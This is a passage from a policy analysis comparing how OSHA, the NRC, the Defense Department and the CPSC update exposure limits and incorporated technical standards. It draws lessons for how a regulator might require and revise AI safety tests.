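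Under the Eleventh Circuit's decision, OSHA had to do four things to support a limit:

1. Estimate the risk to workers at existing exposure levels and explain why it is significant.
2. Explain why the new limit would remove or substantially reduce that risk, as far as feasible.
3. Show, for each affected industry, that available or foreseeable technology can meet the limit.
4. Show, for each affected industry, that the cost would not threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure.

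The last two findings, on feasibility, are needed for each industry that uses a substance. If each of the 428 substances were used in just five industries, OSHA would need more than 5,000 findings (428 × 2 for risk, plus 428 × 5 × 2 for feasibility). OSHA had instead made most of its feasibility findings for broad sectors of the economy.

Parts of the rulemaking record were weak. OSHA appeared to have based its limit for bismuth telluride on a single study, which found almost no effects in animals at several times the limit. It cited no studies at all for aluminum welding fumes. For vinyl bromide, it chose a limit that, by its own estimate, would still leave 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, and explained that it lacked time for a fuller analysis. To judge whether dry cleaners could afford a limit on their main solvent, it compared the cost with the sales and profits of all personal services,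 including barbers and funeral homes.

The judges accepted that a bulk rule might be the only practical way to revise the limits, but they told OSHA that it "must get authorization from Congress" before trying it again. OSHA returned to enforcing the old limits on March 23, 1993. Its 1989 rule had included a clause that kept the old limits in force if a court struck down the new ones. In *Air Contaminants* (1993), the notice that formally restored the old limits, OSHA wrote that many of them were out of date. It skipped notice and comment for the restoration because it was only carrying out a court decision.

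OSHA tried again in 1995 on a smaller scale. It narrowed 60 priority substances to 20 and then to seven, studied those for several years, and ended the project without proposing a rule. It dropped some of the seven because exposures had already fallen or companies had adopted controls voluntarily, and others because the feasibility work would have cost too much.

### Fifty-eight standards in thirty years

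GAO examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA finished from 1981 to 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months from the first public sign of work to the final rule. The slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years, and the fastest, the 1989 rule on exposure limits, took 15 months.

The average time to finish a standard rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s and then fell to 91, so the process did not slow steadily. But OSHA finished 47 standards from 1981 to 1999 and only 11 from 2000 to 2010, which fits the argument that agencies respond to a burdensome process by attempting fewer rules.

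The officials and experts GAO interviewed mainly blamed three things for OSHA's slow rulemaking. First, Congress and presidents had added procedures since 1980, such as small-business panels, which take about eight months. Second, new political appointees changed priorities. In one case, OSHA used nearly 50 standards staff instead of the usual five to rush out an ergonomics rule, which Congress then overturned. Third, courts review OSHA's standards more strictly than most agencies' rules, requiring "substantial evidence" in the record.

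These are informed opinions, and GAO did not measure how much time each cause added. According to Safety+Health's *A delayed process*, Revae Moran, who directed the study, said nobody had documented why the scaffold standard took 19 years.

### Silica, from 1997 to 2021

Silica is a mineral in sand, stone and concrete. Workers who breathe its dust can develop lung cancer and silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. OSHA's silica rule shows how long it can take to update the limit for one substance, even when the agency wins in court.

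- **1997:** OSHA staff begin work on a standard, by GAO's account. Senator Tom Harkin put the start in 1974, according to Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*.
- **August 23, 2013:** The White House budget office releases the proposal after more than two years, according to Silica Safe, a website on silica hazards.
- **March 25, 2016:** OSHA publishes the final rule. It sets a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, half the old limit for general industry and a fifth of the one for construction, as the law firm Ogletree reported.
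- **June 23, 2016:** The rule takes effect. Safety+Health's *OSHA releases long-awaited final rule on silica* gives compliance dates of June 2017 for construction and June 2018 for most other employers.
- **December 22, 2017:** The D.C. appeals court upholds the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace*.
- **June 23, 2021:** The last deadline in the original schedule passes, for dust controls in hydraulic fracturing.

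The final rule came only about 31 months after the White House finished reviewing the proposal, which is roughly a seventh of the time between 1997 and the final rule. OSHA expected the rule to prevent 642 deaths a year, so the delay probably led to many deaths.

Mines have a separate regulator, which issued its own silica rule in 2024. In November 2026 it proposed changing the rule's monitoring and medical requirements while keeping the exposure limit, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026).

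States that run their own workplace safety programs can set stricter limits than OSHA's, and some kept the 1989 limits after the court decision. In November 2026 California proposed a much lower limit for trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent. By a state board's estimate, the solvent would give cancer to 106 of every 1,000 workers over their lifetimes under the existing limit, but to only one under the new limit, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026). OSHA had told the Eleventh Circuit that it would include trichloroethylene in its next round of updates.

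### Comments or proof?

Notice and comment alone seems to explain little of this delay. In 1988 and 1989, OSHA took 226 days to go from proposing limits for more than 400 substances to issuing a final rule, including a hearing, and the court found the time for comment sufficient. In GAO's averages, 54 of the 93 months came before the proposal. The comment process accounts for only part of the other 39 months, which also include White House review and further analysis.

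OSHA can issue a temporary emergency standard without taking comments if it shows that workers face "grave danger" and that the standard is necessary. Skipping the comments did not help much, because the agency still had to prove its case. It issued nine emergency standards from 1971 to 1983, and courts blocked at least part of five. In the last case, OSHA estimated that six months of a lower asbestos limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the projection too uncertain. OSHA had issued no others by the time GAO reported in 2012.

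The demand for proof doesn't fully explain how long standards take. Safety standards took eight and a half years and health standards a little over six, even though experts told GAO that health standards are harder to issue. This may be partly because Congress or the courts had set deadlines for more of the health standards. The nine standards with such deadlines averaged 55 months, and the other 49 averaged about 100.

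The EPA, by comparison, can set technology-based standards for sources of the more than 180 toxic air pollutants on a list from Congress, without proving that each pollutant is dangerous. Wagner and colleagues found that these standards still took about five and a half years. Evidently, a lot of technical work and political conflict remains even when an agency doesn't have to prove risk.

It is hard to divide the delay more exactly between the comment process and the burden of proof, because much of what commenters dispute is the proof. But the need for separate findings on each substance clearly made a bulk update impracticable, even though OSHA could take comments on all 428 at once.

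### The same demand in an AI testing rule

If Congress made an agency show that a dangerous AI ability already posed a significant risk before requiring a test for it, the agency's best evidence would come from evaluations like the ones it wanted to require, and AI companies would hold much of that evidence. For chemicals, OSHA can often use records of disease among exposed workers. There is no comparable record of biological attacks planned with AI, and testing is meant to prevent such attacks. RAND's early finding that language models gave attackers no measurable advantage would have counted against requiring a test.

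Feasibility would be easier to show for an AI rule than it is for OSHA, which covers more than eight million worksites in nearly every industry. An AI rule with a high computing threshold might cover only a few developers in one industry.

Updating the tests would be the larger problem. By law, OSHA must show that significant risk remains under the current limit before tightening it. An AI regulator with the same burden would have to show that models passing the old test were still dangerous before replacing it. Leaked answers, or the fact that every model passed, would not be enough. Even OSHA's fastest standard took 15 months, while the best scores on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight. Combining updates for several dangers in one rule would save time, but all of them could be struck down if the evidence for some was poor.

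Congress could avoid much of this by listing the dangers itself, as it did with toxic air pollutants, and leaving the agency to justify only the tests. It could also repeat the 1971 shortcut and let the agency adopt existing tests without comments or findings. That would get a rule started quickly, but the power would have to be renewable. Some of GAO's experts wanted Congress to let OSHA revise outdated health standards in groups this way. GAO warned that skipping the usual steps could weaken the standards' scientific support or burden employers needlessly.

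Regulators should arguably also need less proof to require a test than to set a limit. In *Benzene*, the Supreme Court described monitoring and medical testing as a way for OSHA to collect the evidence for a stricter limit later. AI evaluations similarly gather evidence about a model's risks. A statute could require proof of significant risk before a regulator blocks a model's release, but not before it orders a test. Developers would then have to pay for some tests of dangers that turn out to be minor.

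## Nuclear engineering codes at the NRC: incorporating a standard by reference

OSHA copied a private list of exposure limits in 1971 and never caught up with the later editions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, also relies on privately written standards, but it has regularly adopted new editions of the most important ones. Each new edition becomes binding more than three years after it comes out. That delay is tolerable in reactor engineering, mostly for reasons that do not apply to AI tests.

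### What the law requires of a citation

An agency generally can't enforce a rule against people who have had no notice of it, so it has to publish its rules in the Federal Register. Section 552(a)(1) of title 5 lets the agency incorporate an outside document by reference, which means citing it instead of reprinting it. The document must be "reasonably available" to the people it affects, and the Director of the Federal Register must approve. Whatever the agency makes mandatory in the document then binds people as if the agency had printed it in full.

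Incorporating a standard by reference mainly keeps the Code of Federal Regulations shorter, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a small federal agency that advises the others on procedure. It also lets agencies use expertise they don't have. In the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, Congress directed agencies to use consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Circular A-119, from the president's budget office, contains the instructions for carrying out the act. It defines a consensus standard as one developed through a process that is open and balanced, follows fair procedures, allows appeals, and ends in general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity.

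The Office of the Federal Register's regulations, in 1 CFR part 51, limit each approval to one edition of a document and exclude future revisions. References in federal rules are therefore normally static. If the standards body publishes a new edition, the old one remains the law until the agency amends its rule. A dynamic reference would apply to the new edition automatically, but ACUS says agencies may not use one when they incorporate material into a rule.

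This restriction lets anyone work out what the law required on a given date and gives the public a chance to comment on the text that binds them. It also stops a private group from changing a federal duty by itself, a power that could raise constitutional problems. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry.

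### From a new edition to a binding rule

Section 50.55a of the NRC's regulations makes parts of two codes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) binding on nuclear plants. The Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code covers the design, construction and inspection of components such as reactor vessels and pipes. The other code covers the testing of components while a plant is in service. ASME's committees include manufacturers, insurers, inspectors, plant owners and the NRC. The committees have issued a new edition of the boiler code every two years since 2012.

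The NRC most recently adopted the 2021 edition of that code, in its *American Society of Mechanical Engineers 2021–2022 Code Editions* (2024). It proposed the next update in its *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026), and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives the planned completion date.

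| Step | 2021 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| ASME publishes the edition | July 1, 2021 | July 1, 2023 |
| NRC proposes to adopt it | August 8, 2023 | February 27, 2026 |
| NRC publishes the final rule | August 30, 2024 | January 20, 2027 (planned) |
| Rule takes effect | September 30, 2024 | To follow the final rule |

ASME's 2021 edition took 1,187 days, or 39 months, to become binding. By then the 2023 edition had been out for 15 months, so the update was already out of date when it took effect. The same thing had happened with the 2019 edition, which the NRC adopted in October 2022, and it will happen again with the 2023 edition, because the 2025 edition is already out. Unlike OSHA, though, the NRC has kept adopting new editions, with a fairly steady lag.

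About 65% of the 1,187 days passed before the NRC proposed a rule. That is surprising, because the agency starts reviewing changes before ASME publishes them. Its staff debate the technical case for each change in ASME's committees while the edition is still in draft. They then discuss the changes with colleagues, and NRC management approves a position on each one. Part of the wait may be because the NRC handles editions one at a time. It proposed incorporating the 2021 edition only after finishing the rule for the 2019 edition, and the 2023 edition only after finishing the rule for the 2021 edition.

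The delay probably does little harm. The NRC estimates that adopting the 2021 edition would save the industry $650,000 to $720,000 in total, depending on the discount rate, and that adopting the 2023 edition would save the industry and the agency together $9.5 million to $11.7 million. These are small sums for an industry that runs reactors worth billions, though they leave out safety benefits that the agency did not price. New editions usually widen, narrow or clarify particular provisions without changing the code's general approach, so a pipe that passes inspection under a slightly old edition is still very likely to be sound.

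Plants also take time to adopt new editions. They have traditionally updated their inspection programs every ten years, and the NRC loosened that schedule in 2024. A code change can therefore take far longer to reach an operating reactor than to enter the regulations.

An old edition of an AI test would be much less dependable. AI time horizons would double almost eleven times in 1,187 days at METR's latest doubling time.

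### Conditions on the private text

The NRC can adopt an edition of the ASME code with conditions, which it prints in section 50.55a next to the citation. Some conditions add safety requirements, and others excuse plants from provisions that research or experience has shown to be too cautious. Since 1999 the agency's commissioners have required staff to identify and justify every part of a consensus standard that staff leave out.

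The 2023 edition shows why the power matters. An appendix to the code covers mechanical clamps, which plants can fit around a damaged pipe. Earlier editions prohibited these clamps on the most safety-critical piping (Class 1), piping that is part of the containment boundary, pipes wider than six inches, and pipes wider than two inches that carry hot or high-pressure fluid. ASME removed all four prohibitions, and the NRC proposes to restore them.

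Some of these changes stemmed from the NRC's own decisions. The agency had let individual plants use clamps on certain containment piping, and ASME used those approvals to justify a general permission. For the widest pipes, ASME relied on a single approval, for a discharge line whose failure would not have stopped the system from removing heat. The NRC objects that this approval covered one clamp in a harmless place, while the general permission allows an unlimited number across a system.

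Under a dynamic reference, these permissions would have taken effect as soon as ASME published them. An agency could try to object, but it would have to notice the problem and act before publication. With the static reference, nothing changes until the NRC has read the new text and agreed to it.

Sometimes the review leads the NRC to drop its own requirements. Since 2002 it had rejected ASME's five-year certification period for some of the people who inspect components, and kept the older three-year period. In August 2024 ASME sent the agency evidence from other industries and countries that five years was enough, and argued that hands-on practice had improved. The NRC now proposes to accept the five-year period. It also proposes to limit a condition on underwater welding to older editions, because ASME has added the missing requirements to the code.

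An AI regulator that cited an outside test would need a similar power, and would probably use it more. Evaluators could change a scoring rule for good scientific reasons and accidentally make a legal threshold easier to meet. But reviewing every change takes expert staff, and the NRC also participates in ASME's committees for years before its review. An agency that first saw a new test when it was published would have much more to learn.

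### Alternatives between editions

ASME also publishes code cases, which are alternatives to particular provisions, between editions when users of the code ask for them. The NRC reviews each one and lists those it accepts in regulatory guides. Regulatory guides are normally nonbinding, but the NRC incorporates these into section 50.55a, so a plant may use a listed case without asking permission. A separate guide lists the cases that the NRC has not approved.

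This arrangement used to save only limited time, because the list is part of the rule and the NRC had to amend the rule whenever it added a case. In November 2021 the commissioners directed staff to streamline the process, and in July 2024 the NRC announced that it would use direct final rules for cases that need no conditions and are unlikely to attract serious objections. An agency publishes a direct final rule without first proposing it, and withdraws it if it receives significant adverse comments.

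The NRC (2025) published its first direct final rule for code cases on September 26, with comments due by November 25. The NRC (2026) confirmed that the rule had taken effect on January 26, 122 days after publication. Incorporating the 2021 edition of the boiler code had taken 419 days from proposal to effective date. This comparison overstates the advantage of the direct final rule, which covered only uncontroversial cases, and the count leaves out the technical review, but the procedure still saved time. However, the agency took almost four years to start using it after its commissioners had asked for a more efficient process.

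A plant operator that can't wait for a code case may ask the NRC to approve an alternative for that plant alone, under paragraph (z) of section 50.55a. The operator must show either that the alternative provides an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that following the rule would cause hardship without a compensating gain in quality or safety. The NRC can grant the request without amending any rule. ASME may later write such approvals into the code, as happened with the pipe clamps. Experience with individual exceptions can then inform the general rule, provided that somebody checks whether the experience supports it.

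Code cases and plant requests are both voluntary, so they work best when a company wants something newer, cheaper or more flexible. Under an AI rule, developers might use similar procedures to replace a test whose faulty checks made their safeguards look weak, and the regulator should probably approve the change. But developers would rarely ask for a harder test, so making tests harder would still depend on the regulator.

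### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations on May 23, 2025. The largest resulting proposal for reactors, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let plants request alternatives to anything in section 50.55a. They can currently request them only for paragraphs (b) through (h), and need a formal exemption from the others. The two tests for approval would stay the same. The proposal would also let companies offer their own risk-based or performance-based criteria in place of many prescriptive requirements elsewhere in the NRC's rules.

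These changes would make the regulations less dependent on any one edition of a standard. They would also move more technical decisions out of public rulemaking and into individual reviews, where outsiders may find it harder to follow what the agency has accepted. The NRC expects the whole package to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

The proposal runs to just over 550 pages, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The agency published it on July 16, 2026, closed comments on August 31, and planned as of September to issue the final rule on February 26, 2027. On that schedule, the rewrite of reactor licensing would take 225 days from proposal to final rule, compared with 388 for the routine adoption of the 2021 boiler code. The NRC may miss the date, and a court may find that it hurried, but the plan is another sign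 of how much political will can speed up rulemaking.

### A reference stuck in 1991

Another part of section 50.55a has gone without regular updates. It cites a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) for the electrical and control systems that shut down a reactor and keep it safe. The NRC adopted the 1991 edition in April 1999, when it was eight years old. New reactor applications still had to meet that edition in December 2025, when the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adding the 2018 edition. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed October 30, 2026, as the planned date for the final rule.

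Control systems changed far more than pressure vessels over those years, as plants moved from analog equipment to software. Backup systems that run the same software can all fail from the same bug, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The 2018 edition, unlike the 1991 edition, has a clause on these failures. The NRC would make binding only the clause's first sentence, which requires designers to address common-cause failures that could disable a safety function. It would treat the rest, which describes ways to do so, as guidance, because its 2022 policy also allows other methods.

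Splitting the clause this way may help the rule last, because designers will probably always have to address common-cause failure, while the accepted ways of doing it will keep changing. An AI rule could likewise require developers to test for a dangerous ability and leave the choice of test to a document that the agency can revise without rulemaking. But developers would then have more room to argue that an easier test satisfies the requirement.

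When the NRC cites a newer edition of a standard, existing plants don't necessarily have to meet it. The requirements in Section 50.55a depend on when a plant got its construction permit. Plants with permits from before 1971 can keep the protection systems in their original licenses, and those with permits from 1971 to May 1999 may follow an even older IEEE standard. Rebuilding a plant's controls for every new edition would be expensive. Running a new test on an existing AI model costs developers much less, so there is less reason to exempt older models from it.

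### What ACUS found about outdated references

The NRC's problem is common across the government. Emily Bremer studied incorporation by reference for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), covering public access, updating, and how agencies get a citation approved. ACUS based Recommendation 2011-5 on her work. It concluded that notice and comment takes significant agency resources, even when the agency is only adopting a new edition of a document already in its rules. Updating may be an "immense challenge" for agencies such as OSHA, whose statutes require more than the basic procedure.

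Bremer's study also found agencies that had reduced the problem, some by declining to penalize companies for following a newer edition that was at least as good as the one in the rule. This would help the employers GAO described, who broke OSHA's rules by following current standards. ACUS endorsed the practice but wanted agencies to publish the principles they use, since otherwise a company can't tell which newer editions it can follow without penalty. It also recommended that agencies take part in standards committees, to anticipate revisions, and use direct final rules for uncontroversial updates, both of which the NRC now does.

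ACUS recommends that an agency put the reference in a binding rule, rather than in guidance, if it intends to require compliance. When officials treat guidance as mandatory, companies bear the burden of a rule without the chance to comment on it.

The boldest proposal was for Congress to let anyone petition an agency to adopt a revised standard. The petition would list the changes, explain why they serve the purpose of the rule, and estimate their costs and benefits. The agency would publish a notice of the petition and take comments. If it then found the update beneficial and consistent with the rule's purpose, it could issue a final rule immediately, without the other steps that rulemaking normally requires.

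This procedure seems to address the main source of delay. In the ASME case, most of the time passed before the proposal, and a petitioner would do much of the work needed at that stage. However, the procedure depends on somebody wanting the update enough to prepare the petition. A standards body might, because it wants to sell the new edition, and so might companies that already follow it. For a harder AI test, the likely petitioners would be researchers and advocacy groups, who may lack the data to estimate what the test would cost developers.

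Congress has not adopted the general procedure, although it lets revised standards for some children's products take effect by default. ACUS had more influence on public access. According to its *Incorporation By Reference*, the budget office used ACUS's recommendation as the basis for its 2016 guidance on judging whether a standard is available to the public. The Federal Register office also refers agencies to the recommendation.

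### A dynamic reference in defense contracts

Defense contractors hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. A standard clause in their contracts requires them to protect it by following Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The clause used to require the edition in effect when the Defense Department invited bids, unless the contracting officer authorized another. The requirements therefore stayed fixed within each contract but changed for new contracts as soon as NIST published a revision.

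NIST published Revision 3 on May 14, 2024. Twelve days earlier, the Department had issued a memo, called a class deviation, that replaced the open-ended wording with a reference to Revision 2. Without the memo, companies bidding on new contracts in late May would have had to meet requirements that were a few days old.

The Department said that it wanted a more deliberate transition for industry and time to align its own programs. Contractors scored themselves against the 110 requirements in Revision 2, and the Department was about to launch a certification program, with outside assessors, that used the same list. Revision 3 regrouped the requirements into 97. It also left the responsible agency to set many values, such as how many failed logins a system should allow, and the Department had not yet set them.

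The freeze has since become harder to undo because the Department's certification rule of October 2024 cites Revision 2 by name. The reference once updated automatically, but changing it now requires notice and comment. Revision 2 was still the edition for certification when the requirement began to appear in contracts in November 2025, 18 months after NIST had replaced it. The Department published its values for Revision 3 in April 2025, which suggests that it intends to adopt that revision, but it will have to amend the certification rule first.

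The clause's dynamic reference had worked for years, and a delay of a year or two before each new revision took effect might have avoided the emergency, so the episode doesn't rule out dynamic references. It does show that a dynamic reference updates only the text. Training, scoring systems and assessors also have to change, and the law cannot make them change immediately. An AI testing rule would have the same difficulty if it tied a safety threshold to a score on a particular test, because 60% on the old version may mean something quite different from 60% on the new one.

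It also matters who controls the document. NIST is a federal agency that sells nothing to the Defense Department's contractors, but a dynamic reference to SWE-bench Verified would have let OpenAI revise a legal test for its own models. A regulator could reduce this risk by citing only tests that an independent body maintains, if suitable ones exist, or by keeping the power to reject a revision before it takes effect.

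### Who may read the law

Private standards bodies usually hold copyright in their standards and sell copies to fund their work. When an agency makes such a standard binding, people may have to pay to read the law. ACUS called access perhaps the greatest challenge agencies face in incorporating standards by reference. Limited access affects companies and also commenters, who can't comment usefully on a standard they can't read. People may also have to buy more than one standard, because a cited standard often cites others.

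ACUS left the copyright question to the courts and looked for a compromise. It encouraged agencies to ask copyright owners for free read-only copies, at least during the comment period, and to consider availability when choosing between standards. Many standards bodies now offer free online reading rooms.

Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that publishes legal materials, posted complete copies of standards that governments had written into law. Three standards bodies sued: ASTM, the National Fire Protection Association and a society of heating and cooling engineers. They argued that copying would destroy the sales that fund their committees. Without that income, they said, they might have to charge people to take part or write fewer standards, and taxpayers would have to fund the replacements. They also said the reading rooms already let everyone see the law.

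Public.Resource.Org answered that people need to be able to copy, search, quote and print the law, and that a read-only page often prevents this. It also said that no private group should be able to set terms for reading a legal requirement.

In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the D.C. appeals court ruled that the nonprofit's free, noncommercial posting was fair use, an exception to copyright. The court did not decide that a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law, so a company that sold copies might well lose a similar case. The court found the evidence of financial harm to the publishers weak, partly because standards bodies revise their standards faster than regulators update the references, so professionals still buy the current edition even when the old one in the rule is free.

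Standards bodies have since asked Congress for protection. The Pro Codes bill would let them keep copyright in a standard that becomes law, as long as they post it online for the public to read for free. Supporters see this as a fair exchange that preserves the funding and guarantees access. Opponents, including library groups, object that the bill would require only read-only access and would undercut the 2023 decision. In July 2024 a majority of the House voted for the bill, but not the two-thirds that the fast-track procedure required. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

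Free access to an AI test would let developers train their models on its questions and answers. Neither side of this dispute had to consider that problem, because reading the boiler code helps an engineer build a better boiler. Yet section 552(a)(1) requires a cited document to be reasonably available to the people it affects, who under an AI testing rule are the developers.

An agency could get around this by citing a public document that describes how to build, run and score the test, and leaving the actual problems to a testing body that keeps them secret. The body could then replace them regularly without a new rulemaking, but outsiders could not check them. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading individual tasks and their hidden checks, so a secret test would need independent auditors who are allowed to do the same.

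## Children's products at the CPSC: revised standards that take effect by default

Congress has reversed the usual procedure for children's products. When ASTM, one of the three standards bodies that sued Public.Resource.Org, revises a safety standard that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has adopted, it reports the new edition to the CPSC. That edition becomes law 180 days later unless the CPSC objects within the first 90. The nuclear regulator, by contrast, has to act before a new edition binds anyone.

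### How a revision becomes law

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 told the Commission to issue binding standards for durable infant and toddler products, such as cribs and bath seats, and made ASTM's toy standard mandatory. Each infant standard had to be substantially the same as the voluntary one, or stricter if that would further reduce the risk of injury. The toy provision had an update clause from the start, and Congress added a similar one for infant products in August 2011. A Commission lawyer, Pollitzer (2012), in *ASTM’s Revisions to Safety Standards for Durable Infant or Toddler Products*, called the result "nearly automatic updating". For an infant product, the U.S. Code sets out these steps:

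1. ASTM revises a standard that the Commission has adopted, and notifies the Commission.
2. Within 90 days, the Commission may tell ASTM that it has determined that the revision "does not improve the safety" of the product and that it is keeping the existing standard.
3. Otherwise the revision becomes binding 180 days after the notice, or on a later date that the Commission sets.

The Commission also issues a direct final rule to update the edition named in its printed regulations, but the revision would bind manufacturers without that rule. Once the revision is in force, states can't keep a different requirement for the same risk unless they get an exemption.

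The Commission can object to a revised standard only on safety grounds. When a commenter asked it to consider what a new crib standard would cost manufacturers, it replied in *Safety Standard for Full-Size Baby Cribs* (2026) that Congress had made the revision binding unless it failed the safety test.

The toy clause (*15 USC 2056b*) has the same two periods but also lets the Commission adopt "a section of the revision" instead of all of it. The infant clause lacks this wording, so the Commission has to accept or reject the whole edition.

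Congress chose a different procedure in a December 2022 law on furniture that tips over. The Commission has 90 days to decide whether a revised voluntary standard is good enough and, if it is, must adopt it through section 553, according to the U.S. Code. If the Commission does nothing, the old standard stays in force.

### Toddler beds, 2011 to 2026

The Commission issued its first toddler bed standard in April 2011, based on ASTM's 2009 edition with some stricter requirements of its own. CPSC (2026) counts ten later revisions by ASTM. The main ones went as follows:

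- **2011 edition:** ASTM notified the Commission on May 16, 2012. The Commission rejected the edition because it left out several of the stricter requirements from the federal rule.
- **2013 edition:** ASTM gave notice on September 25, 2013, and the edition became binding on March 24, 2014.
- **2015 edition:** ASTM gave notice on April 6, 2015, and the Commission rejected the edition on June 23.
- **2016 edition:** The Commission let it take effect and updated its regulations in February 2017.
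- **2018 edition:** ASTM never notified the Commission, so the edition never became binding.
- **2019 edition:** The Commission let it take effect and updated its regulations in October 2019.
- **2026 edition:** ASTM approved it on February 1 and gave notice on March 2. Its effective date was August 29.

The 2015 rejection resulted from a mistake. ASTM had added a requirement for side rails, which can trap a child, but had accidentally left out the tests. Its committee was already voting on a correction, but ASTM did not withdraw its notice, so the 180 days kept running. Commission staff warned that beds with dangerous rails might go untested (Pollitzer, 2015, *ASTM's Revisions to Toddler Bed Standard*). The edition would have become law without the tests if the staff had not noticed the omission, but the commissioners voted 5–0 to reject it 12 days before the deadline (CPSC, 2015, *RCA*).

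The 2026 edition shows how the Commission reads the test for objecting. Staff reviewed the changes, which included replacing "pounds" with "lb", and concluded that none affected safety. The Commission could have rejected the edition, because a revision with no effect on safety literally "does not improve" it. It let the edition take effect, explaining that it had not made the determination required to reject it. In practice, a revision doesn't have to make a product safer, as long as the Commission doesn't think it makes the standard worse.

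The 2026 edition took effect 209 days after ASTM approved it, compared with 1,187 days for the NRC's adoption of the 2021 boiler code. The default also removes the need for an official to decide that toddler beds deserve a rulemaking, which may matter more than speed. Up to seven years passed between toddler bed editions, so ordinary rules could have kept up even if each took 401 days, the median for major rules, provided the Commission had started one for every edition.

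### Bassinets and the limits of the default

A revision takes effect by default only if ASTM notifies the Commission and the revision is acceptable. The Commission issued a bassinet standard in October 2013. ASTM then revised its own standard five times but notified the Commission only of the fifth revision, in 2022, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Bassinets and Cradles* (2025).

The Commission unanimously rejected that revision on September 23, 2022. *Joint Statement of Chair Hoehn-Saric and Commissioners Trumka and Boyle* (2022) explains that the revision was weaker than the existing standard and would have allowed compact bassinets, which have no legs. Parents can put these on a bed or a countertop, where they may tip over or fall. A separate federal rule on infant sleep products prohibited compact bassinets.

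The Commission then also tried ordinary rulemaking, and proposed its own bassinet rule in April 2024. ASTM approved a new edition of its bassinet standard on August 1, 2025, and notified the Commission on August 25. The edition's effective date was February 21, 2026. The default route took less than seven months from ASTM's approval, while the ordinary rule was still unfinished after 20 months.

But the whole update took much longer. The 2013 requirements stayed in force for more than 12 years, and nearly three of those years passed between the rejection and the next acceptable edition. A regulator that relies on a private committee for new text can't make the committee write faster.

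### Seventeen revisions

Revisions can be counted for four products from the Commission's notices. The overall rate of rejection may be different, because the count covers only revisions that ASTM reported and the Commission regulates many other infant products.

| Product | Accepted in full | Accepted in part | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler beds | 2013, 2016, 2019, 2026 | None | 2011, 2015 |
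| Full-size cribs | 2011, 2013, 2019, 2025 | None | None |
| Bassinets | 2025 | None | 2022 |
| Toys | 2011, 2016, 2023 | 2008, 2017 | None |

The Commission accepted 12 of the 17 revisions in full and two in part, and rejected three. Both partial acceptances were for toys, for which the statute allows partial acceptance. ASTM's 2008 edition dropped the section on toy chests, but the CPSC kept it in the law. The 2007 section therefore stayed in force alongside later editions, according to CPSC's *Acceptance of ASTM F963-11 as a Mandatory Consumer Product Safety Standard* (2012). In 2017 the Commission voted 3–1 to accept the new toy edition except for one exemption, according to CPSC's *Proposed Revision of ASTM F963 Mandatory Standard* (2017). The acting chairman wanted to accept the exemption too.

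The partial option would have helped with the toddler bed standard in 2015, because the Commission could have kept any useful changes and left out the faulty section. But it also makes the law messier, because a toy maker may have to consult two editions of the same standard.

### A year with one commissioner

In May 2025 President Trump fired Hoehn-Saric, Trumka and Boyle, the three commissioners who had signed the bassinet statement. That left two members, Acting Chairman Peter Feldman and Douglas Dziak, who could act as a quorum for up to six months, according to Morrison Foerster's *It Takes Three to Quorum*. On August 22, the day Dziak left, they voted to delegate almost all of the Commission's powers to the chairman, as Arnold & Porter's *CPSC* (2025) describes. These included the power to approve or disapprove revised voluntary standards.

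Feldman was the only commissioner for almost a year. The commission regained its quorum on September 8, 2026, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

The Commission continued to accept new editions of the standards, for bassinets in December 2025, crib mattresses in February 2026, gates in April, and cribs and toddler beds in May. Some made substantial changes. The crib edition, for example, added requirements for cribs with mesh sides, including a rigid barrier to stop a child from getting trapped between the mesh and the mattress.

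Much of this continuity comes from the statute, under which an edition takes effect even if the Commission does nothing. Rejecting an edition was legally riskier, because a company that wanted it could have argued that one commissioner had no authority to block it. So when an agency like the CPSC is short of members, it keeps getting updates but may lose its power to stop bad ones. An agency that has to adopt each edition itself may instead lose its power to adopt good ones.

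Staffing matters too, because engineers have to find the faults within 90 days. After more than a year of cuts, former employees feared the agency was weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026).

An appeals court upheld the commissioners' firings in September 2026, and a judge closed the case on November 30, according to *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, 2026). A future president can presumably replace commissioners who reject revisions that the president favors.

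### Industry influence and public comment

Manufacturers sit on the ASTM committees that write these standards, and the 2022 bassinet revision supports the concern that they use their seats to weaken the standards. In *CR comments to the CPSC on the revision to the voluntary standard*, Consumer Reports urged the Commission to keep the existing rule.

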